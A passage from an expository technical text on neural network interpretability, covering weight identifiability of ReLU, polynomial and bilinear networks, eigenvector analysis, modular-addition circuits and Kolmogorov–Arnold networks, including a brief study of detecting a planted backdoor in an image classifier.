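4. Follow each of the other boundaries to the points where it bends, and calculate the weights of later layers from the bends.

For example, the boundary of the unit ReLU(f − ¼) turns from x₁ = ¼ to x₁ + x₂ = ¼ where the second unit switches on. This shows that the second unit's contribution has the same weight as the first unit's. If its weight were three times as large, the boundary would follow x₁ + 3x₂ = ¼ instead. Bends also show the order of the layers. Where two boundaries cross and one of them bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer.

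Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, including networks trained on MNIST with 784 inputs. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had ten units. The errors in the recovered weights were very small, though the method missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. The number of outputs they had to compute to recover the first layer grew only in proportion to its number of units. The networks were small even for 2019, and adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

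The method needs the boundaries of every two linked units to cross, since otherwise there is no bend to measure. In some cases where they don't cross, such as when the two units are never on together, the function doesn't determine the weight between them. Grillo and Montúfar also point out that Rolnick and Körding's theorem proves uniqueness only among networks that satisfy its assumptions, so a network that doesn't satisfy them might compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a range of weights for which no other network of that architecture computes the same function.

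Kinks don't always show which layer a unit is in, either. The function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) has kinks along three rays that meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three sets of weights for it, each with a different ray coming from the first layer. This ambiguity occurs only for exceptional weights.

### How many ReLU networks are identifiable

For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a complete test that uses only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. Leaving aside exceptional weights, a network fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

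- Some second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never on.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- Every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while its other weights and its bias are negative. That first-layer unit's switch then leaves no trace, as in the example with s.

If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, about 85% of networks with two layers of five units are identifiable, and about 99% of those with two layers of ten. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a fast procedure for deciding whether two networks of this kind compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable in the worst case. The two results are consistent because the fast procedure doesn't cover networks with exceptional weights or wide first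 layers.

The weights of deeper networks are harder to work out from the function. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random networks of each size and estimated the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights could alter each network's function. The maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. If a network is below this maximum, its weights can also change continuously in other ways without altering the function.

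| Inputs and units per layer | At the maximum, 3 hidden layers | At the maximum, 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because any error in the estimate would make it too low. The figures are also for random weights, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to later work. Still, the figures suggest that hidden freedom is normal in deep, narrow ReLU networks.

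Depth also makes it harder to find the changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* addresses such cases, where the change must involve at least three layers at once. It uses a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, and presents its result as a complete answer for ReLU networks.

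### Polynomials, GELU and SiLU

Networks that apply a single polynomial everywhere are more uniform than ReLU networks. If one typical setting of the weights is identifiable, Grillo and Montúfar note, then all typical settings are. The degree matters, however. With squares,

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²

so two units that read x and y separately compute the same function as two that read their sum and difference. Higher powers remove this freedom. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) approaches deep polynomial networks without biases much as Sussmann's theorem approaches tanh, by asking whether the units' outputs are linearly independent. It proves this in some cases, but the general conjecture is still open.

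GELU and SiLU networks are smooth but lack the uniqueness of tanh networks. SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, and the same is true of GELU, so the identity at the start of this section works for both. As with ReLU, the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias can therefore sometimes be flipped without changing the network's function. Unlike ReLU units, however, GELU and SiLU units cannot be rescaled freely. They are also never exactly flat over an interval, so a later unit cannot switch off and completely remove an earlier unit's effect.

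Units with piecewise activations are easier to locate, since an analyst can find a kink by computing ordinary outputs. Tanh is better for proving that no other weights give the same function, because all its units leave singularities that the proof can use. Someone who explains a ReLU network through its weights should first rescale the units and check for any that are always on, always off or masked by a later layer.

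## Layers that multiply two linear maps

A network can be polynomial without having any pieces. In a bilinear layer, each unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) * (Vx)

W and V are matrices of weights, and * multiplies two lists entry by entry. A third matrix, P, combines the products into the layer's outputs. Each output is given by a single quadratic polynomial for all inputs. The layer therefore has only one piece, which satisfies the premise that the pieces are few enough to survey, but it is less clear whether a person can understand that piece.

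Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, calls these layers "mathematically much easier to analyze" than standard ones, because a three-way table of numbers, or third-order tensor, describes the whole layer. The entry for output a and inputs i and j is the coefficient of x_i x_j in that output. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that no such table exists if one of the two linear maps is followed by a non-linear activation function.

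### Turning products into squares

Take a unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂. Its part of the table is a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the first row and second column. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, we can share the 1 equally between the two off-diagonal entries, which makes the matrix symmetric. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen at right angles to each other. Here they are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. So

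x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

Each square depends on one direction in the input space, and no term mixes the two directions.

The same steps work for any weighted combination of outputs, such as a classifier's score for the digit 3. We add up the outputs' matrices with the same weights and find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the total. The combination then equals

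λ₁ (v₁·x)² + λ₂ (v₂·x)² + …

with at most one term per input. Dropping the terms with the smallest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to the matrix with that many terms. A combination can also be simpler than its parts. The outputs x₁x₂ and ½x₁² + ½x₂² each need two squares, but their sum needs only one, ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)².

Each squared term is large when the input matches its eigenvector or the negative of that eigenvector. A single bilinear unit can therefore compute XOR, because (x₁ − x₂)² equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The ReLU network f needed three units and seven regions to compute the same function. The drawback is that the bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x unless it has biases, which add linear and constant terms.

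### Eigenvectors of an image classifier

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They computed the eigenvectors for each class's score and drew them as images.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Some negative eigenvectors detect signs that the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors mostly detect edges, for example around the gap between trouser legs.

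Eigenvectors can also explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than they lowered the other scores.

The top eigenvectors were similar in separate training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the network's size (1 means the same direction). A few of them also account for most of the network's accuracy. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

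Readable pictures are weak evidence on their own. Sattelberg and colleagues also got digit-like pictures from a one-layer ReLU network, although those pictures came from a different map for each region. The pictures also depend on training. When no random noise was added to the training images, the bilinear eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. This helps to spot overfitting, but the clearest pictures come from networks trained with noise.

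Two further experiments tested whether the eigenvectors show what the network computes. The first used a public challenge to find the hidden rule in an MNIST classifier, which answered "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and used the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. However, their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network. The task also suits the method unusually well, because a squared projection responds to both a picture and its negative.

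In the second experiment, they built adversarial masks, patterns that cause errors when added to an image. They calculated each mask from the top ten eigenvectors for a digit, without running the network or using any images, so that it would activate one eigenvector and none of the other nine. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the network misclassified more images as 3s. For a network trained without noise, they could confine the mask to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. This experiment is stronger evidence than the pictures because it uses the eigenvectors to predict how the network will fail.

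### A circuit for "not good"

Pearce and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers on simple children's stories. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a layer's inputs and outputs, then used the layer's weights to work out how the input features combine.

One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its largest coefficients multiply a feature for negation by a feature that promotes negative words such as "bad". Neither input feature has much effect alone, so the layer computes something like a logical "and" of the two.

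Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the eigenvalues ½ and −½ of x₁x₂. The two squares nearly cancel if only one of the two inputs is present, but the positive square is much larger if both are. When the output feature is active, these two eigenvectors alone predict its strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for the strongest activations. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this example.

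They therefore checked many features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave most features a correlation above 0.75. These figures again cover only inputs on which the feature is active. They also depend partly on the autoencoder used to extract the features. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction of the activations improved only slightly.

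### Where the eigenvectors fall short

An analyst using the method must first choose a meaningful combination of outputs. In a one-layer classifier, the analyst can use the class scores. Inside a deep network, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which need data, so the analysis no longer uses only the weights. A related calculation can find the most important output directions from the table itself. On MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

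Eigenvectors are also at right angles to each other, and a network's features need not be. Suppose a layer adds the squared projections on two directions 45 degrees apart:

x₁² + ½ (x₁ + x₂)²

The eigenvectors lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, with eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29. The first is halfway between the two features and the second is far from both, so an analyst who read only the eigenvectors would find neither feature. The analyst also couldn't tell from the function which pair of directions is the features, because both pairs of squares add up to the same polynomial.

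A single eigenvector can also represent two patterns. In an eigenvector for the digit 1, the positive part responds to strokes that slant one way and the negative part to strokes that slant another way.

Later work uses quadratic features to describe the activations of language models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) defines each feature as a product of two weighted sums, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) groups such features to describe curved structures that a single direction would not capture. As the example above would suggest, the spaces these groups span were stable even though the individual features were not.

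### Adding on a clock

Researchers can write down all the weights of a polynomial network for one small task, modular addition. This is adding on a clock with p hours, where p is prime. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has one output for each possible answer. Its answer is the one with the largest output.

Choose a frequency k, and turn the two numbers and a candidate answer into angles a, b and c by multiplying each by 2πk/p. Then cos(a + b − c) is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other. By the addition formulas,

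cos(a + b − c) = (cos a cos b − sin a sin b) cos c + (sin a cos b + cos a sin b) sin c

The first layer's weights can store the sines and cosines of a and b, and the output weights can store those of c. That leaves four products to compute, so a bilinear layer needs four units per frequency. If the units square their sums instead, each product needs two units, because a product is a difference of two squares. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives an exact construction with eight squared units per frequency.

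For example, to add 3 and 4 on a five-hour clock with k = 1, the outputs for 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The largest is for 2, which is the answer. On a 97-hour clock with one frequency, the output for the right answer is only 0.002 higher than the next highest. Adding the outputs for all 48 frequencies gives 48 for the right answer and −½ for each of the others.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had earlier found a simpler recipe that is only approximate. Each of his units computes

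(cos(a + φ₁) + cos(b + φ₂))²

with random shifts φ₁ and φ₂, and its output weight is cos(c + φ₁ + φ₂). When we multiply this out, the shifts cancel in the term with cos(a + b − c) and remain in all the others. With many units, the other terms average out to almost nothing, so the outputs become more accurate as the layer gets wider.

Gromov's trained networks approximately followed this pattern. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than his formula requires, because training can produce better shifts than random ones.

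Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, later explained why the pattern appears. Their theorem, as restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), covers networks that have at least 4(p − 1) units that square their input and that separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin. Every unit in such a network has a single frequency and shifts that cancel in this way, and the network uses every frequency.

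Polynomial units don't guarantee a formula for the weights, though. Gromov's networks could also learn modular multiplication, but he could not write down weights for it.

### The same task with ReLUs

Gromov found that his weights also work with ReLU if the layer is wider, but he had no proof. Squaring a cosine wave gives only a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of the wave, so the result also contains the original frequency and infinitely many higher ones, which other units have to cancel.

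Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how trained ReLU networks manage this. They studied a small transformer with fixed attention and 512 ReLU units, trained to add on a 59-hour clock. Their explanation starts from a layer with infinitely many units, whose shifts φ cover the whole circle. The sum over units then becomes an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos((a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(a + b − c)

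A real network approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one per unit. Across the network's four main frequencies, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Without checking every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every unit they checked had the same main frequency in its input and output weights.

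More recent proofs also rely on wide layers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) show that ReLU networks with suitable wave-shaped weights and random shifts almost certainly add correctly as their width approaches infinity.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) suggests that the ReLU acts as a substitute for a square. When the ReLU in trained networks was replaced without retraining, accuracy stayed perfect with |x|, x² or x⁴ but fell almost to zero with x or x³. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and only the |x| term helps with this task. To analyse training, the paper switches to squared units because they are more tractable.

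This compares polynomial and piecewise-linear units fairly directly, on the same problem, and the polynomial ones are clearly easier to analyse. But adding angles requires multiplying sines and cosines, so the task favours units that multiply.

### Several bilinear layers

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. To analyse a two-layer network, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg find the second layer's eigenvectors and then treat each as an output direction for the first layer. With 300 dimensions per layer, this can produce 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for one digit. In their MNIST network, only about two second-layer eigenvectors per digit were prominent, so they could still interpret the network. They doubt that the approach alone would be useful for very large models.

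*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by keeping one table per layer instead of writing out the full polynomial. Its algorithm ranks the directions between each pair of layers by how much they matter to the whole network, then removes the least important. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, it could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

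The reduced network was readable, with edge detectors and rough digit shapes in its first layer. This was partly because its first two bilinear layers were almost linear. About 90% of their strength came from multiplying an input by the constant 1, which leaves the input unchanged apart from scale. The constrained networks that Chu and colleagues explained were also easy to read partly because they were barely non-linear. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to read.

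Keeping a table for each layer also lets us compare whole networks, whereas even testing two deep ReLU networks for equality is intractable in the worst case. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate a similarity score for polynomial networks directly from the weights. For single-layer networks, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. For deeper networks the full calculation takes too much computation, so they remove only the redundancy within each layer. Two networks that compute the same polynomial in different ways, such as x₁² times x₂² and x₁x₂ times x₁x₂, may therefore score below 1.

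To test the score, they planted a backdoor in a one-layer house-number classifier by labelling every training image that contained a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time and had little noticeable effect on normal images. They then measured how sharply several similarity measures separated versions of the network saved before the attack from those saved after it.

| What they compared | Separation |
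|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Polynomials | 0.24 |
| Polynomials for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The polynomial score detected the change and linked it to the digit 9 without using any images containing the diamond. But it needs an earlier, clean version of the network for comparison and doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

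### Polynomial transformers and their cost

To make a whole transformer polynomial, designers also have to replace standard attention, which uses softmax, a function containing exponentials, to set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bilinear attention multiplies two patterns, each quadratic in the input. Applying the result to the tokens adds one more factor of the input, so each attention layer has degree 5, and two layers reach degree 25. The largest model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied their score to was a two-layer transformer of this kind, with 2.9 million parameters and no other layers between the attention layers.

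Larger bilinear models are possible, but they need to perform well against standard designs. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with two similar designs, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in a six-layer language model of about 30 million parameters. ReGLU passes one of the two sums through a ReLU before multiplying. SwiGLU, which is common in current language models, uses a SiLU instead. The table shows the loss, a measure of prediction error.

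| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each training step took longer. Pearce and colleagues also cite a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did better than ordinary ReLU layers in language models. For image classification, Dooms and colleagues describe their bilinear networks as equal in accuracy to ReLU networks, but in their results for one to four layers, the ReLU networks were more accurate by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

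Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, with either SwiGLU or bilinear layers and either softmax or bilinear attention. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. But bilinear attention added 10% more parameters, and in smaller models the polynomial versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the smaller models' settings favoured softmax, and estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better overall. His models also normalise some quantities inside attention in a way that isn't polynomial. He reported only the models' performance and was still working on interpreting them.

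*Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes the need to train from scratch as the main practical obstacle, because existing models use gated layers such as SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a possible way round this. They gradually changed the SiLU in the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, into a linear function while continuing to train the model. After 400 million tokens, compared with the 3 trillion used to train the original, the loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary continued training, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model keeps its softmax attention, so an analyst can write each bilinear layer as a table but can't write the whole model as a polynomial.

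## Networks whose links are spline curves

In most networks, a link multiplies its input by one number, and the unit at the end of the link applies a curve to the sum of its inputs. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moved the curves to the links. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, training gives each link its own curve, and the units only add. Each curve has a single input, so an analyst can plot it and perhaps recognise a parabola or a sine. The curves consist of cubic pieces, but smooth curves work about as well, so the success of KANs doesn't seem to depend on the pieces.

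Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of n inputs in a bounded range can be built from addition and functions of one variable, with 2n + 1 units in a single hidden layer. These one-variable functions may be fractal, so their curves may be hard to read. Liu and colleagues therefore use smoother curves and as many layers as the task needs, and the theorem does not cover such networks.

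### Knots and grids

Liu and colleagues build each curve by dividing the range of the link's input into G intervals. The division points are called knots, and together they form the grid. The curve is a cubic spline, which means that it is a single cubic polynomial on each interval and that neighbouring cubics have the same value, slope and curvature at the knot where they meet.

The network stores the spline as a sum of G + 3 fixed bumps, called B-splines, and learns a height for each. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives the example of a grid with 50 intervals and 53 bumps, of which only four are non-zero at any one input. The bumps are zero outside the grid, so the training program keeps moving the grid to follow the values that reach each link.

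The original design also adds a smooth term to every link:

φ(x) = w₁ SiLU(x) + w₂ spline(x)

A standard KAN is not strictly piecewise polynomial, because each link also contains a SiLU term. This term covers every input, which makes training easier. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, add that splines alone would turn the whole network into a high-degree polynomial. More exactly, it would be one polynomial per region, with a degree of up to 27 after three layers. The SiLU term is a drawback for exact analysis, because Tarski's procedure can't handle its exponential.

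### A product from six curves

A KAN's units cannot multiply, but the network can still compute a product by using

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

This takes two hidden units and six links.

| Link | Curve |
|---|---|
| x to unit 1 | x |
| y to unit 1 | y |
| x to unit 2 | x² |
| y to unit 2 | y² |
| unit 1 to output | u²/2 |
| unit 2 to output | −v/2 |

For x = 3 and y = 4, the units hold u = 7 and v = 25, and the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12.

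Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five hidden units to multiply two numbers, then pruned it to two units. The remaining curves were straight lines and parabolas that combined to give the product, so a person looking at the six plots could work out that the network multiplies. But another run could give different plots, because the formula ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 fits the same six links and is equally correct. The eigenvectors of a bilinear unit also give this formula.

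### Turning curves into formulas

Liu and colleagues go from data to a formula in four steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the average size of each link's output, and a second penalty that favours a few strong links over many weak ones.
2. Remove every unit whose incoming or outgoing links are all weak.
3. For each remaining link, pick a function f from a list (sine, logarithm, square and so on) and fit c·f(ax + b) + d to the curve.
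4. Replace the splines with these functions and train the numbers a, b, c and d a little longer.

"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" demonstrates this procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). Pruning left one hidden unit and three links, whose curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After the last step, the program printed the correct formula, with 3.14 for π.

Some of the networks used shortcuts. One computed x/y for positive numbers as exp(log x − log y). Another learned how velocities add in special relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues had expected this to take five layers, but two were enough because the expression equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and someone who did not know of it could have discovered it from the plots.

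They also tried a research problem from knot theory, the study of knotted loops (unrelated to the knots of a spline). The task was to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps tell knots apart, from 17 other measurements. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had already found that the signature is close to a simple expression in three of those measurements, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), which predicts it with 83.1% accuracy.

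The best formula that Liu and colleagues extracted automatically reached 84.0%, but it is several lines of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. Two shorter ones reached only 62.6% and 71.9%. When they told the program to look for a ratio of polynomials, it returned

4.76 λμᵣ / (3.09 μᵢ + 6.05 μᵣ² + 3.54 μᵢ²)

with 82.8% accuracy. This resembles the mathematicians' expression, but the researchers had supplied its general form. In a separate search for relations among all 18 quantities, KANs rediscovered three known ones and found nothing new.

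Liu and colleagues see this kind of guidance from a scientist as an advantage. They argue that programs that search directly for formulas tend to return either the right answer or nothing useful, whereas a scientist can look at a KAN's curves, guess that one is a hyperbolic cosine, and test the guess. The curves can also show a relation that has no short formula.

### Are the pieces what makes a KAN readable?

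If a unit adds the curves from four inputs, each with five intervals, the knots divide the four-dimensional input space into 5⁴ = 625 boxes, and the unit can compute a different polynomial on each. Because the unit only adds curves of one variable, four plots contain the same information as the 625 polynomials and are easier to read. Smooth curves, which have no pieces, would be just as easy to plot.

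Researchers have since built KANs with many other kinds of curve. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) lists versions with Fourier series, wavelets, Chebyshev polynomials and radial functions (bell-shaped curves around fixed centres). *SW-KAN* (2026), which uses another family of polynomials, notes that any sufficiently regular family of one-variable curves will work. If KANs were readable because their curves are built from pieces, extracting formulas from these smooth versions should be harder.

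In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) trained KANs on ten physics equations, once with cubic splines and once with smooth radial functions, and fitted a formula to each link as in step 3. The formulas from the smooth networks had a lower average error on seven of the ten equations. These results give no sign that piecewise curves help, but with at most three runs per equation, they don't show that smooth curves are better. A low error also doesn't guarantee a readable formula.

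Each bump covers only a few intervals, so new data change the curve only locally. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and it still fitted the earlier peaks after learning the later ones, while an ordinary network did not. A researcher can also make the grid finer without starting again, by fitting a finer spline to the old one and continuing to train. In theory, doubling the number of intervals can cut the error by a factor of 16, provided that smooth curves can represent the function. In Liu and colleagues' test, the error fell by a factor of about eight. Once the network has about as many parameters as there are training examples, making the grid finer raises the error on new data.

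### Does the same formula come back?

Over a limited range, different functions can have almost the same graph. Between −1 and 1, for example, 8 − 8 cos(x/2) stays within 0.021 of x². A program that fits one link at a time may return either function, depending on small details of the training run. At x = 10, the cosine function gives 5.7 and x² gives 100, so the choice matters to a scientist who wants a law that holds beyond the data.

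Sovrano and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the random seed, network width, penalty strength and number of pruning rounds. When they fitted link by link, minor changes often led to different functions and different final formulas. On one equation, the formula's mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

Their remedy is to try each candidate function inside the network. Starting with the most important link, the program inserts each of 25 functions in turn, retrains the whole network for 100 steps, records the error and undoes the change. It then keeps the function with the lowest error and moves on to the next link. On the equation above, the average error fell to 0.74. On another equation, the median error across all the widths, penalties and pruning schedules fell from 9.49 to 0.02.

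This method gave the lowest median prediction error on seven of the ten equations, and fitting smooth radial curves link by link did best on the other three. Low prediction error is only indirect evidence that repeated runs give the same formula. The search is also slow, because it takes 2,500 training steps per link (25 trials of 100 steps), whereas one ordinary round of training took 200 steps for the whole network.

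A spline may not resemble any short formula. Bagrow and Bongard checked how many of the links that affect the output matched one, using four sets of real data and 30 trained networks for each. The strict test in the table allows one function from the list and an error of 1% of the curve's standard deviation. The loose test allows a sum of up to three functions and an error of 10%. They ran both tests on standard KANs and on their own version, S2KAN, which can choose formulas during training.

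| Data | Standard KAN, strict | S2KAN, strict | Standard KAN, loose | S2KAN, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wings | 10.5% | 22.4% | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| Strength of concrete | 0% | 77.8% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| Power plant output | 0% | 35.5% | 74.5% | 92.9% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0% | 19.4% | 33.9% | 65.9% |

In three of the four cases, a typical standard KAN had no links that passed the strict test. In S2KAN, each link starts as a mixture of ready-made functions and a spline, with a switch for each term, and training penalises every term that stays on. S2KAN was slightly more accurate than the standard KAN on wings and power plants, and slightly less accurate on the other two. For concrete, it used 61 curves instead of 448. The comparison favours S2KAN somewhat, because the functions in the test overlap with those it uses in training.

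The concrete networks also show that an accurate KAN can have implausible curves. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the standard KAN, which had the lower overall error, predicted a noticeable loss of strength at some age for 63.5% of recipes. S2KAN did so for 8.8%. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two networks also differed in other parts of their training, so the formulas may not fully explain the gap.

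### Accuracy and cost

A spline link needs at least G + 3 parameters where an ordinary link needs one, so a KAN has far fewer links than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues report that KANs still had lower errors than ordinary networks of the same size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. They also found that, on one differential equation, a KAN was 100 times as accurate with about a hundredth of the parameters.

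These tasks suit KANs, however. Liu and colleagues concede that the differential equation may be an unfair test because its solution is a short formula. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, they found the two kinds of network comparable on average. In predicting the signature of a knot, their KAN reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's network reached 78.0% with 300,000. But another group soon reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters, so the KAN could be much smaller than DeepMind's network mainly because the problem needs far fewer parameters than DeepMind used.

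KANs are also more similar to ordinary networks than they look. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) notes that ordinary networks can have learnable activation functions too, and that researchers had already used splines for this. Apart from the SiLU term, a KAN layer is equivalent to replacing each input with the values of its G + 3 bumps and then taking ordinary weighted sums. The bumps can be built from cubed ReLUs. KANs differ in that each curve must take its input from only one unit, which also makes the plots possible.

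Liu and colleagues say KANs train about ten times slower than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, mainly because each link has its own function, so a computer can't apply one shared function to a large batch of numbers. They regard this as an engineering problem and suggest letting groups of links share a curve. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Transistor Compact Modeling* (2025) also describes KANs as generally harder to train. The delay hardly matters for a network of a few hundred parameters.

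### Larger and deeper networks

Small KANs can fit on a page. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) uses one with 20 links and 280 parameters in place of an ordinary network with 4,482 parameters. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger KAN to predict electrical properties of crystals. It has 128 inputs and 16 hidden units, so 2,064 links before pruning, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

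Fronzi and colleagues extracted formulas for the most influential links, but these are hard to interpret because the 128 inputs are coordinates that another neural network computes from the crystal's structure. A formula may relate a property to the sine of a coordinate with no known physical meaning. The researchers also accepted a formula if it explained 90% of a curve's variance, so the typical error can be almost a third of the curve's standard deviation, about three times what Bagrow and Bongard's loose test allows.

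Depth causes a similar problem even when the inputs have names. In the product example, the inputs to the last two links, x + y and x² + y², are easy to keep in mind. In a larger network, the input to a second-layer link may be the sum of ten different curves, a quantity nobody can name. The input to a third-layer link is a sum of curves applied to such sums. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, argue that a deep KAN, once written out, can be as opaque as an ordinary network. Bagrow and Bongard likewise warn that a network with a short formula on every link can still produce an unwieldy expression overall.

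One approach is to make the network shallower. In *Optimized Architectures*, Bagrow and Bongard gave each layer its own output and used training to select one output and discard all later layers. They produced small, accurate networks by combining this with the removal of individual links, which was not enough on its own.

In the networks of Faroughi and colleagues, each unit instead ends up with one function from a list, which it applies to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. They report that this recovers the correct terms in several test problems, though it does not solve the problem of predicting beyond the data. Such a network has the layout of an ordinary one, with a choice of smooth activation functions and no splines.

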